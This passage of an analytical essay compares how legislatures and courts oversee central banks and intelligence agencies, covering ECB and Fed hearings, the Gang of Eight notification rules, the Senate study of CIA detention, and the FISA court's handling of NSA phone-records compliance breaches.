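The most favourable evidence on this point comes from *Central banks in parliaments* (Fraccaroli, Giovannini and Jamet, 2020), an ECB working paper. The researchers collected 211 transcripts of hearings with the Bank of England, the ECB and the Fed, covering roughly two decades from 1999, and measured the share of words in each that related to price stability, employment and financial stability. Price stability came up more at the Bank of England and the ECB, where it is the main goal, and employment came up more at the Fed, which also has an employment goal. The researchers took this as evidence that hearings are "fit for purpose".

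That conclusion is stronger than the method supports. The counts include the central banker's own words, so a governor who talked at length about inflation would raise the score even if nobody asked about it. The comparison is also between the Fed and only two European institutions, which differ from it in much besides their mandates.

Fraccaroli and colleagues also measured tone by subtracting negative words from positive ones. Hearings were more negative when inflation was further from 2%, as one would expect if legislators were reacting to performance. But this link was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for the amount of private credit in the economy. Tone was more strongly linked to uncertainty, which they measured by counting "uncertain" and related words in the same transcripts. Negative words may also reflect a speaker's politics. In *Ideology and monetary policy*,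 Fraccaroli and other co-authors examined more than 1,900 speeches by MEPs from 128 parties. Tone towards the ECB was linked mainly to a party's stance for or against Europe, and less to whether it was on the left or the right.

Engagement between the two sides is a better test of a hearing than how often they mention inflation. Schonhardt-Bailey, Dann and Chapman (2022), in *The accountability gap*, compared British and American hearings from 2006 to 2009. They used software to measure how far legislators and central bankers discussed the same themes, then coded selected exchanges by hand for features such as partisanship and the quality of the responses. Earlier research on legislatures had led them to expect better discussion in the United States, where party discipline is looser, but they found better discussion in Britain. British members used almost no partisan rhetoric and kept more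 closely to monetary policy, while American members appealed more to their constituents.

This agrees with Akbik's doubts about Congress, although the period and method were different. Shared themes are probably necessary for useful questioning, since legislators cannot assess an explanation if the two sides are discussing different things. But they are not sufficient, because a committee and a central bank can share the same mistaken view.

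Akbik and Diessner (2024), in *Police patrols, fire alarms, or ambulance chasers?*, studied why MEPs ask the questions they do. They classified 976 questions from the Monetary Dialogue and 528 from separate hearings on the ECB's supervision of commercial banks, all asked between 2014 and 2021.

| Type of question | Monetary policy | Bank supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Police patrol: checks the ECB's work on the member's own initiative | 21% | 30% |
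| Fire alarm: reacts to an event or complaint about the ECB's work | 29% | 39% |
| Planning bureau: promotes the member's agenda for the future | 19% | 21% |
| Ambulance chaser: takes a position on news outside the ECB's responsibilities | 31% | 10% |

Members used half of their questions on monetary policy to examine the ECB's conduct, compared with 69% of their questions on bank supervision. In some of the other monetary policy questions, they asked for the ECB's views on national elections or the future value of the Chinese currency. The same committee holds both kinds of hearing, so the character of its members is unlikely to explain the difference.

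Akbik and Diessner attribute it mainly to clearer rules. EU law sets out the ECB's supervisory tasks in detail, whereas in monetary policy MEPs have little beyond the 2% target to judge the ECB by. But members of this committee also help to write the law on bank supervision, so they may know more about the subject. A more precise mandate for monetary policy would improve the questions if clearer rules are the reason, but would help less if the reason is knowledge.

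The figures also depend on what counts as oversight. When an MEP urges the ECB to do more about climate change, Akbik's later study classes this as a strong question because it demands a change. The study with Diessner classes the same question as "planning bureau" and does not count it as control. Kreppel and Tomasi (2025), in *Oversight, Accountability, or Influence?*, avoid some of this confusion by separating the three aims in their title. They coded MEPs' questions, related them to each member's country, national party and European political group, and found that members used the dialogue for all three purposes. Trying to influence the next decision is a different aim from finding out whether the last one served the public.

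### Whether any answer changed policy

All these studies measure what people said in hearings, and none of them can show that an answer changed what a central bank did.

Even a witness's agreement is hard to interpret. In March 2021 Ernest Urtasun, a Green MEP, asked Lagarde whether the ECB could treat climate change as part of its main task of keeping prices stable, and she said yes. An answer like this gets the highest grade in Akbik's scheme because the bank is accepting a request for change. But the ECB was already revising its position on climate, so it may have agreed to something it intended to do anyway. To tell whether the question made a difference, a researcher would need to know what the bank planned beforehand, perhaps from internal drafts, and what it did afterwards.

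Transcripts can also understate the effect of hearings, because they leave out any decision that a governor dropped to avoid defending it in public. One MEP told Akbik and Diessner that members look for public commitments because a promise made in public is more likely to be kept. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by listing the commitments in past transcripts and checking how many the ECB kept. Because careful witnesses promise only what they expect to deliver, researchers would also need to check how often the ECB carried out plans it had not promised in public.

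A large effect on interest rates might not be a success, since central banks are independent to keep politicians from setting rates. Akbik therefore treats a well-reasoned defence as the most one can realistically expect from an independent bank, and warns that being too willing to comply could damage its credibility. Hearings can more safely influence other things, such as how a bank explains its forecasts or whether it examines who gains from its bond purchases.

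### Specialists or a wider committee

Good questions take preparation, and few legislators have time for it. An interviewee in Akbik and Diessner's study said that only a few members attended the preparatory meetings before each Monetary Dialogue. Some MEPs had stopped going to the dialogue itself. The committee commissions briefing papers from outside experts, such as the European Parliament's *How the ECB can stay in a ‘good place’* (2025), requested for the hearing of 3 December 2025. A member can take a good first question from a paper but will struggle to follow up without mastering it.

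Some scholars have proposed a small subcommittee specialising in the ECB, whose members could return to the same subject at each hearing and notice when an explanation had changed. British experience gives the proposal some support, since Commons select committees concentrate on oversight, while the congressional committees that question the Fed also write legislation. But party politics also differs between the two countries, and Schonhardt-Bailey and colleagues' comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the committees' roles.

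The ECB's powers have meanwhile grown to affect more people in more ways, which is a reason to involve more of their representatives. A small group of specialists might also come to think like the central bankers they question. *Political voice on monetary policy* (Ferrara, Masciandaro and colleagues, 2022) shows what a narrower committee might lose. According to SUERF's summary, *The political Phillips curve in the euro area*, the study used a statistical method that groups words into topics to analyse the Monetary Dialogues from 1999 to 2019. It found that MEPs spoke less about the ECB's main task and more about other things when unemployment was higher in their own countries.

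MEPs from countries with high unemployment who ask these questions may be reporting harm from monetary policy that does not show up in the euro area's average inflation rate. They need no training in economics to do this, and specialists from countries with low unemployment might not think to ask. Someone who wants MEPs to check the ECB against its mandate will still see these questions as a distraction.

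The case for having specialists question witnesses is strongest on technical matters, such as whether a forecast was sound or a bond purchase worked, because a questioner who cannot follow an answer cannot press the witness on it. The case is weaker on how much unemployment to accept to bring inflation down faster. A subcommittee of specialists could ask the technical questions and leave the unemployment question to the full committee, as long as the subcommittee explained to the other members in ordinary language which choices the ECB was making.

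## Secret briefings to a few legislators: intelligence committees

Spy agencies mostly answer to legislators in closed sessions, so the public usually cannot read their answers and check them later, as it can with a central banker's. In the United States, one committee in each house of Congress does most of the oversight. Committee members hear secrets that other legislators do not, and for the most sensitive operations the president may tell as few as eight of the 535 members of Congress.

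### The Church Committee and its successors

Until the mid-1970s, subcommittees of the congressional Armed Services Committees nominally oversaw the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and other intelligence agencies but generally trusted them to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. In 1974, journalists reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The agency had also been active in Chile and Southeast Asia without Congress knowing. That year Congress barred spending on covert action (attempts to influence events abroad while hiding the American role) unless the president explained to Congress why the action mattered to national security.

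In 1975 each house set up a temporary committee to investigate. The Senate committee, led by Frank Church, documented CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders, the opening of Americans' mail, and an FBI campaign to discredit Martin Luther King. Church blamed much of this on the agencies' "immunity from congressional oversight". The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

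These committees authorise the agencies' budgets each year, hold hearings and run investigations. A 1980 law requires the agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed", including about illegal activities and serious failures. But except for covert action, each agency decides which of its activities are significant enough to report, as the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019) explains. The committees can request information about other activities, but only if they know those activities exist. In *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (2008), Grossman and Simon quote former senator Mike DeWine's complaint that intelligence officials answer questions, "but you have to ask the right questions".

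### Telling eight members

In April 1980 President Carter sent a military mission to rescue American hostages in Tehran without telling the intelligence committees beforehand. The mission failed. Most members accepted the need for secrecy, but the Senate committee's chairman, Birch Bayh, suggested that presidents could tell a smaller group in future, so that somebody in Congress would know. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, his suggestion helped produce the "Gang of Eight" procedure, which Congress passed later that year.

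The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* now requires the president to first sign a finding, a written statement that the covert action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. Normally he reports the finding to both full intelligence committees before the action begins. If he judges that extraordinary circumstances require more secrecy, he may report it only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and the two party leaders in each house. He must give these eight his reasons in writing. The other committee members receive only notice that he has made such a report and a general description.

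Within 180 days the president must either show the finding to all the committee members or give the eight legislators fresh reasons for withholding it. The law does not limit how many times he may renew the restriction. If he tells none of the eight in advance, he must inform the full committees "in a timely fashion". Congress took this to mean within a few days, but President George H. W. Bush reserved a constitutional right to take longer.

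A still smaller group, the Gang of Four, hears about sensitive programmes that are not covert action.

| | Full committees | Gang of Eight | Gang of Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears | All members of both intelligence committees | The four committee leaders and four party leaders | The four committee leaders |
| Subject | Most intelligence activities | Especially sensitive covert actions | Other sensitive programmes, often the collection of intelligence |
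| Basis | Statute | Statute | Custom |
| In writing | Normally | The finding and the reasons for secrecy | Nothing |

Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained in 2006 that members of the Gang of Eight could not take notes, consult a lawyer or discuss what they heard with committee colleagues. Yet no statute stops the leaders from sharing a briefing with their committees, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* concluded that the ban was more a convention than a binding rule. The senators who sponsored the 1980 law had expected the committees to write their own procedures and the eight leaders to decide when to tell everyone else. The committees' rules do not appear to cover the matter, and members who took part said the executive branch had insisted on the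 procedures used. Congress could write its own rules, but a president who disliked them might tell its leaders less.

### What an objector can do

The eight cannot veto a covert action, individually or together. Under the express terms of the 1980 law, a president does not need Congress's approval to begin one.

A member who objects can complain to the president or to the leaders of Congress. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who chaired the House committee, said he once complained to President George W. Bush and got a policy changed. Members can also try to cut off funding. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a reserve fund, which Congress refills each year, so the eight could urge their colleagues not to refill it, but they would first have to tell the committees about the action.

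The best-known objection concerned a programme in which the National Security Agency (NSA) monitored international calls and emails without warrants. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV became the senior Democrat on the Senate committee in January 2003, but his staff told UPI (2005) that he first heard of the programme that July. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. His letter said the programme raised "profound oversight issues" and that its secrecy prevented him from seeking advice. He planned to keep a copy somewhere secure. The digital rights group EFF quotes the journalist James Risen as finding no evidence that Cheney replied.

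Rockefeller published the letter in December 2005, after the *New York Times* had revealed the programme. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said senators had many tools and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools", according to *The Washington Times* (2005). He recalled no objection from Rockefeller at the briefings they had attended together, and said Rockefeller had voiced support several times. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House, said she had also written to the administration but could not release her letter because it was classified.

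Roberts had a point, because Rockefeller could have taken his worries to the other members who knew about the programme. But they were no substitute for a lawyer or a technical adviser. Without an agreed record of the briefings, no outsider could tell whose memory of them was right. The letter proves that Rockefeller had doubts, but it did not stop the programme.

Since 2025, members of Congress have also argued about such briefings on open military strikes, which the law on covert action does not cover. Citing CNN's sources, Mack (2025) reported in *Dem Intel Leaders Not Briefed Before Strike, but GOP Was* that the Republican heads of the two intelligence committees knew in advance about the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, while their Democratic counterparts did not. Briefing only members of the president's party leaves out the legislators most likely to object.

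The administration told more members before it struck Iran again in February 2026. According to Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight?*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed the group earlier that week, then called all eight before the attack and reached seven. In January, the administration had briefed the group on the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, only after the operation. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, called the February strikes acts of war that Congress had not authorised. Mediaite's *WH Says ‘Gang of Eight’ Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes* pointed out that notifying eight members does not legally count as approval by Congress. An early briefing lets members argue with the president, but they have no share in the decision if he can go ahead whatever they say.

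### Inexperienced members and a divided budget power

In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that secrecy is only part of the reason oversight is weak and that Congress has weakened itself. She interviewed more than 80 current and former intelligence officials, legislators and staff, and nearly all of them thought oversight was bad and getting worse. She blames limited expertise and weak control over money, and traces both to what members need for re-election.

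Few legislators know anything about spying when they take office. Of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010, two had worked in an intelligence agency. By contrast, typically a third or more of the armed services committees' members had served in the military. Members gain little by learning about intelligence, since they cannot discuss it with voters and it brings their districts few jobs. They have to read classified papers in a secure room, and one staff member estimated that fewer than half did.

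Congress also set term limits that moved members off these committees just as they were learning the work. The House limited service on its intelligence committee to four two-year terms, and the Senate had an eight-year limit until 2005. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics took up half of those eight years.

| Committee | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
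| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Banking | 31% | 23% |
| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |

These figures partly reflect the rules, because ten years is longer than either limit normally allowed. But Zegart also found that most members of the House intelligence committee served four years or less, so the limit alone cannot explain the turnover. Defenders of term limits usually argue that the limits keep members from growing too close to the agencies. Zegart replies that Congress has never applied this reasoning to the armed services committees, which presumably face the same danger.

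Staff did not make up for the members' inexperience. The Senate intelligence committee's full-time staff fell from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, while the Senate Armed Services Committee's staff grew by 59%.

The intelligence committees have weak control over money because Congress has one set of committees authorise programmes and another, the appropriations committees, fund them. The intelligence committees study the agencies but do not provide their funds. Most intelligence money passes through the defence appropriations subcommittees. In 2010 the Senate's subcommittee had 19 members and seven professional staff for a budget of $636 billion. One senator said that it usually dealt with the whole intelligence bill in about 20 minutes.

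Agencies can exploit this division by taking a rejected programme to the appropriators. In 2004 Rockefeller revealed on the Senate floor that his committee had twice voted to end a secret programme he called wasteful, and that the appropriators had overruled it both times. The *New York Times* identified the programme as a satellite whose cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and which could take pictures only by day and in clear weather. The 9/11 Commission proposed giving the intelligence committees both powers. The Senate rejected such a plan by 73 to 24, with every appropriator opposed except one, who also sat on the intelligence committee.

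Defenders of the existing structure reply that several committees may notice things a single committee would miss. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argue that the House and Senate committees provide competing analyses, and that members who also work on defence or foreign policy can judge whether the intelligence is useful. A single powerful committee might also become attached to what it oversees. From 1946 to 1977 Congress had a joint committee for atomic energy, which built up expertise, but critics came to think it had a conflict of interest because it both shaped and oversaw atomic policy.

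Whether a second committee helps depends partly on who can stop a programme. Suppose two committees work independently and each recognises half of all bad programmes. They stop 75% of bad programmes if one objection is enough, but only 25% if both must object. The satellite survived because the committee that had studied it could not stop it alone. However, giving every committee a veto also blocks more good programmes. If each committee wrongly objects to 10% of good programmes, they block 19% when one objection is enough and 1% when both must object.

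### From briefings to documents: the CIA's detention programme

Zegart doubts that full and immediate briefings would improve oversight much, because members would still not know what to ask. The CIA's secret detention of terrorism suspects after 2001 tests this well, because the Senate committee first heard about the programme from officials and later read the agency's own records.

The CIA used its harshest methods, including waterboarding, on its first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, in August 2002. It briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees in September, and they still disagree with the agency about what it told them. Pelosi, who attended as the House committee's senior Democrat, said officials told her they were not using waterboarding. According to the CIA's later list of briefings, they described the techniques already in use. The list also gave four dates for briefings to Graham,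 but after he checked his daily log, the agency conceded that three of those briefings had not happened.

Officials disagreed about which procedure applied to the detention programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Dennis Blair told the Senate committee before his confirmation as director of national intelligence that the programme was not covert action and so should not have gone through the Gang of Eight. The former CIA director Michael Hayden had described it differently.

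The other members of the Senate committee learned of the interrogation techniques on 6 September 2006, hours before President Bush announced that the CIA had been holding prisoners abroad. In *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, Feinstein (2014) recalled that Hayden mentioned a "tummy slap" and presented the methods as minimally harmful.

In December 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations. Hayden told the committee, which had not known the tapes existed, that destroying them was acceptable, partly because Congress had never asked for them. CIA emails later showed that the agency destroyed the tapes soon after its lawyers worried that Congress might find out about them.

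Hayden then offered the committee the written cables about the same interrogations, calling the cables a more than adequate substitute. Four staff members, two from each party, read them and found accounts of brutal, round-the-clock interrogation that differed starkly from his testimony. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole programme.

Over the next four years a small group of staff worked through more than six million pages in a building leased by the CIA, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). They checked 20 cases that the CIA had cited as successes of its coercive techniques against the records. In every case they concluded that the CIA's claim was wrong because the agency already had the information from elsewhere, the detainee's information had played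 no part, or the plot posed no real threat. They also found that the CIA had described the programme inaccurately to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress.

Internal cables are better evidence than a briefing because officers wrote them at the time to run the programme, whereas officials preparing a briefing for senators can choose what to leave out. The documents are also a partial answer to Zegart, since the staff members who read the first cables did not need to be intelligence experts to see that they contradicted Hayden. But she is right that access alone was not enough, because reading the rest took several people years, which no senator could have spared.

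The CIA and the committee's Republicans disputed the study's findings. Kit Bond, the senior Republican, had withdrawn his party's staff from the study in 2009, and the committee approved it in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6. In its response of June 2013, the CIA admitted that it had managed the programme badly, especially early on, but denied having systematically and intentionally misled anyone. It maintained that detainees subjected to the techniques had provided valuable intelligence, and that nobody could know whether other methods would have obtained it. In their minority views, the Republicans also defended the programme's usefulness and objected that the study's staff had interviewed none of the people involved.

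Feinstein answered that a criminal investigation had made interviews impossible, since the CIA would not require its employees to take part while they faced possible prosecution. Her staff had used records of earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general, which covered the same subjects. Her reply is reasonable for the central finding about Congress, because comparing an official's testimony with the agency's records shows whether it was accurate. It is weaker on motive, since interviews could have helped to establish whether an officer who gave a false figure believed it. The dispute over whether the techniques worked is harder to settle, because it is partly about what detainees would have said under other treatment.

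The agency also had some power over its overseers because it controlled their access to documents. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched the computer drives that the committee's staff used in the CIA's building. The committee and the executive branch then negotiated for four months over what to black out in the summary of the committee's study. The committee released the 500-page summary in December 2014, but the full study of more than 6,700 pages stayed classified.

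President Obama had ended the programme in January 2009, before the full investigation began, so the study could not have stopped it. But the study helped bring about a 2015 law that limited interrogators across the government to the methods in the army's field manual. Until then, that limit had rested on an order any president could revoke.

### When the overseer knows but cannot say

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the same committee, knew from classified briefings that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and he thought the public should know too. At an open hearing on 12 March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and, when Wyden pressed him, "Not wittingly."

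Wyden had sent the question to Clapper's office the day before. Afterwards his staff invited Clapper to correct the answer, but Clapper did not. Wyden could not publicly contradict him without revealing the programme. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, but a senator who discloses secrets risks losing his committee seat and his access to further briefings.

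In June 2013 the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents that exposed the programme. Clapper then apologised to the committee for an answer he called "clearly erroneous" and said he had been thinking of a different programme. His false statement had been on the public record, but people who did not already know about the programme could not tell it was false before the leak. Voters who watched the hearing were until then worse informed than if Wyden had never asked, because they had heard an official denial and had no reason to doubt it.

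### The British committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee dates from 1994. The prime minister nominates its nine members from both houses of Parliament, and Parliament appoints them. At first the committee could only ask the agencies for information. A 2013 Act let it require information from them, although ministers can still refuse. Before publication, the committee sends its reports to the prime minister, who can remove material that would harm the agencies' work.

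The committee's record on rendition, the transfer of prisoners between countries outside the normal legal process, resembles the American experience with cables. In 2007 the committee reported no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in extraordinary rendition, which carries a real risk of torture. It later used its stronger powers to examine about 40,000 original documents. Its 2018 report identified 28 cases in which the agencies had suggested or planned rendition operations, or agreed to ones others proposed, and three in which they had paid or offered to pay towards one. The reports do not use identical categories, but the second is much harder to reconcile with the agencies' earlier assurances.

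The British committee also lacked interviews, since the government refused to let it question officers who had been junior at the time. In 2018 the committee ended the inquiry early because it thought the restrictions would prevent a credible result.

In 2025 the committee complained publicly that it had too few staff for the job and said it wanted an office independent of the government. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, employs the committee's staff, controls its budget and contains some of the intelligence bodies it oversees. Because the committee relies on documents, a department that controls the number of staff can limit how many files the committee reads without refusing any requests.

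## Court orders and self-reported compliance: the NSA phone-records programme

The bulk collection of phone records, which Senator Wyden could not mention in public, also needed a court's approval. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, decides in secret whether the government may carry out certain kinds of surveillance for intelligence purposes. Its eleven judges also serve on ordinary federal courts and take week-long turns on duty in Washington. They usually hear only from the government. Unlike the congressional intelligence committees, the court can refuse permission or attach conditions that bind the NSA, but it relied on the NSA to report its own compliance with those conditions.

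### A rule about where searches start

On 24 May 2006 the court first ordered phone companies to give the NSA daily copies of their call records. The records showed which number had called which, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The court renewed its permission about every 90 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive at the University of Michigan.

NSA analysts used the records for contact chaining. They started with one number, listed its contacts, then those numbers' contacts, and could go one step further. If every number had called 40 others with no overlap, three steps from a single suspect's number would reach 65,640 numbers.

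The court therefore restricted which numbers could start a chain. Analysts needed a "reasonable, articulable suspicion", based on specific facts, that the number had links to particular terrorist groups. NSA officials decided whether a number met this standard. For American numbers, the agency's lawyers also had to confirm that the suspicion did not rest solely on activities the First Amendment protects, such as speech.

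The programme's legality depended heavily on this rule. Judge Reggie Walton explained why in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March. Nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating, and he wrote that this alone would ordinarily be enough reason to refuse the collection. The court had approved it because officials swore that it was vital and because the rules tightly limited access to the records.

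### The alert list

Before the court became involved, the NSA had built an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Each day, software compared the list with newly arrived call records and flagged any match for analysts. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the suspicion standard. The NSA was checking the other 15,900 against Americans' call records in violation of the court's orders.

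NSA staff said they had thought the rule covered only "archived" records, meaning those already in certain databases. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", because it would have let the NSA avoid the rule by choosing when to archive the records. The government conceded that the practice broke the orders. The breach was less serious than full searches would have been, because the NSA did not use a match on an unapproved number for contact chaining in the stored records until someone had approved the number.

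The NSA had also described the list wrongly from the start. In August 2006 one of its lawyers drafted the first report to the court, which said that every foreign number on the list met the suspicion standard. He asked colleagues to make sure that everything in the report was "absolutely true", but those who knew the programme did not correct him. At a hearing that month, Judge Malcolm Howard asked the NSA's witness to affirm that the report was true to the best of his knowledge, and the witness did. The NSA gave a similar description in every later report up to December 2008. It blamed a misunderstanding between its lawyers and intelligence staff over the terms in the report.

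Howard's question could not expose the error, because a witness who trusted the report would honestly say yes. A judge would have done better to pick three numbers at random from the list and ask for the written grounds for suspecting each. Given the proportions in January 2009, the chance that all three met the standard was about 1 in 800. The judge would have needed the list itself instead of a summary, but no understanding of the NSA's computers.

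Justice Department lawyers spotted the problem at a meeting with NSA staff on 9 January 2009 and notified the court six days later. The NSA shut the process down on 24 January, 32 months after the court's first order. Until then, the suspicion rule had been only a formality for the alert list, since the court renewed its permission just as it would have if the NSA had complied.

### What Walton suspended

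There were other breaches besides the alert list. In April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records over five days without knowing it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that analysts had to confirm they wanted to search these records. Two analysts then used another 280 unchecked numbers between December 2008 and January 2009. In February 2009 the agency discovered that a second automated tool had been searching with unapproved numbers since May 2006. The NSA admitted that in 2006 no single person had fully understood the system's architecture.

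In his March order, Walton concluded that the NSA had broken the rules so often that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He added that nobody inside or outside the agency could say with adequate certainty whether it was complying.

He let the NSA go on collecting the records because officials had repeatedly told the court that the records were vital, but he suspended ordinary access to them. Technical staff could still maintain the data and test repairs. To search the records for intelligence, the government had to seek the court's approval case by case and state the facts behind its suspicion of each number. If someone's life was in imminent danger, it could search first and notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. The court approved the first batch of numbers on 17 March.

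The government had argued that new software safeguards made further action unnecessary. Walton disagreed, partly because the 2008 software change had not prevented hundreds more violations. The NSA's director had already ordered an engineering review of the whole system, and Walton required a report on the review's results before he would consider restoring regular access. The report had to list every further violation, propose safeguards and include a sworn statement that the NSA had successfully tested its technical repairs.

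Walton did all this without being able to tell whether the NSA's software obeyed the rules. By requiring case-by-case approval, he replaced that question with whether particular facts justify suspicion, which judges decide routinely. He also made the NSA wait for something it wanted until it had explained and tested its own system.

Walton had more difficulty judging whether the programme was useful enough to justify its intrusion on privacy. The NSA cited 275 reports it had sent to the FBI and three preliminary investigations that had followed. Walton replied that merely opening a preliminary investigation did not seem particularly significant. In August the Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009) cited 27 full investigations that the FBI had opened at least partly because of tips from the programme. It also argued that such records might have revealed that one of the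 9/11 hijackers was in San Diego before the attacks. Neither point showed how many terrorists the FBI would have missed without the programme.

The *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), by the independent federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, identified no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Walton could hardly have reached that conclusion in 2009, because all his evidence of the programme's value came from officials who wanted to keep it.

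### How normal access returned

For the engineering review, the NSA (2009) brought technical, legal and operational staff together to draw a diagram of the whole system. They checked 248 components against 93 requirements and found nine new areas of concern. The NSA's compliance office had never audited one database because it did not know the database existed, although later sample checks found no improper searches there. The agency had also approved about 3,000 American numbers without the required legal review. In February it had told the court that it had passed 2,549 numbers to other agencies, but the correct count was 2,883.

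The review blamed a "basic lack of shared understanding" among the people who ran the system, used it, gave legal advice on it and checked it. Each group knew only part of what it needed to know. The court's demand for an explanation therefore also helped the NSA, because it made the agency find out how its own system worked.

The NSA's *Business Records FISA Presentation for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (2009) shows how officials planned to demonstrate the repaired system that September. They set aside an hour of a three-hour session to show analysts at work, including an attempt to search from an unapproved number, which the software would block. Such a demonstration lets a judge see that a safeguard exists, but it covers only the kind of search the presenters choose to try.

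On 3 September, six months after Walton's order, the court stopped requiring the NSA to get its approval for each search, according to an official list of documents reposted by PogoWasRight, a privacy website. Within three weeks, Justice Department lawyers reported two new breaches. NSA analysts had emailed search results to colleagues who lacked the required training. One mailing list apparently included 189 analysts, of whom only 53 had been trained. Walton summoned officials to a hearing, writing in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Further Compliance Incidents* (2009) that the court was "deeply troubled".

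The court nevertheless left the NSA in charge of approving phone numbers for searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* of 30 October gave that power to 23 designated officials and allowed up to 125 analysts to search the records. Software had to log each search. At least twice before the order expired, Justice Department lawyers had to review the searches and a sample of the reasons for approving numbers. The NSA had to report weekly on what it had shared outside the agency and get the court's permission before introducing any new automated search.

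Checking only the reasons for approvals would have missed the alert list, because nobody had approved most of the numbers on it. The order was stronger because it also required a review of actual searches and gave the court a say over automated ones. The court had learned of the September breaches within weeks, far sooner than it had learned of the alert list, but it still depended on the executive branch. When it renewed the programme in 2013, it reviewed the government's own 30-day reports and a summary of a compliance meeting between officials, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013).

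### The same failures with internet records

The court had already seen similar failures in a programme that collected bulk records of internet communications, which included details such as email addresses but were not supposed to include the contents of messages. The court first approved the programme in 2004, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Walton, J.) (October 2009)*. Here too, analysts could start searches only from accounts that met the suspicion standard, and the orders also limited which categories of data the NSA could collect.

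During the first authorisation period, the government admitted that the NSA had collected more than the court allowed. Officials who understood the order had not properly explained it to the people who carried it out. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly asked whether the NSA had collected any unapproved categories of data. The deputy secretary of defense answered that the NSA's director had told him it had not, but added that the agency's inspector general had not finished investigating. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion*, which reviews the programme's history, says that the assurance was untrue.

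Kollar-Kotelly had asked a precise question, but the official who answered it relayed someone else's assurance before anyone had finished checking. The court also adopted a government proposal for NSA lawyers to inspect samples of the data at least twice in each 90-day period. But the government later acknowledged that the NSA had exceeded its authority the whole time it collected data under these orders. Inspecting samples therefore gives little protection if the inspectors do not recognise violations or do not report them.

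After the alert list came to light, Walton ordered the government to check whether the internet programme had the same fault, because the two programmes had similar rules. He did not need technical knowledge to suspect that the NSA, having misread a rule in one programme, might have misread it in the other. The NSA found and stopped another improper way of searching. It also found that about 47 analysts from the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had used a shared database containing information about Americans that the NSA had not screened as the court required.

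The NSA had stopped collecting internet records by the end of October 2009. The government later asked to restart the programme in an expanded form, and the court granted part of the request.

### The 99% approval rate

After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, critics called the court a rubber stamp because it approved more than 99% of applications. Walton (2013), by then the presiding judge, replied in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee that this figure counted only final applications. The government normally submits a draft a week earlier. One of the court's lawyers checks the draft, often phones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. If the judge is unwilling to approve the application, the government can revise or withdraw it before it is counted.

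The court then began counting these changes. In a second letter, Walton (2013) reported that 24.4% of matters between July and September 2013 had involved substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. The count excluded corrections of typing errors. He believed the three months were typical, but acknowledged that it could be a matter of judgement which changes were substantive and whether the court alone had caused them. CIO, a technology magazine, reported that Joel Brenner, a former NSA inspector general, thought the letter supported his view that the court was not a rubber stamp.

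The figure is good evidence that the court did not simply sign whatever it received. But it does not show whether the changes were made to the applications that most needed them, and it could not reveal breaches that happened after approval. Walton wrote that judges and staff spent more time on applications for bulk phone records than on ordinary ones, partly because the bulk applications came with detailed reports on how the NSA was using its authority. Until 2009 those reports described the alert list falsely, so a judge could read them carefully and change the wording of an order without noticing that the agency was breaking it.

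Walton also pointed out that ordinary federal courts had refused only 5 of 13,593 applications for criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012. The secret court is therefore not unusual in having a high approval rate. But criminal defendants can challenge wiretap evidence at trial, while most targets of intelligence surveillance never learn that they were monitored.

### What Congress changed in 2015

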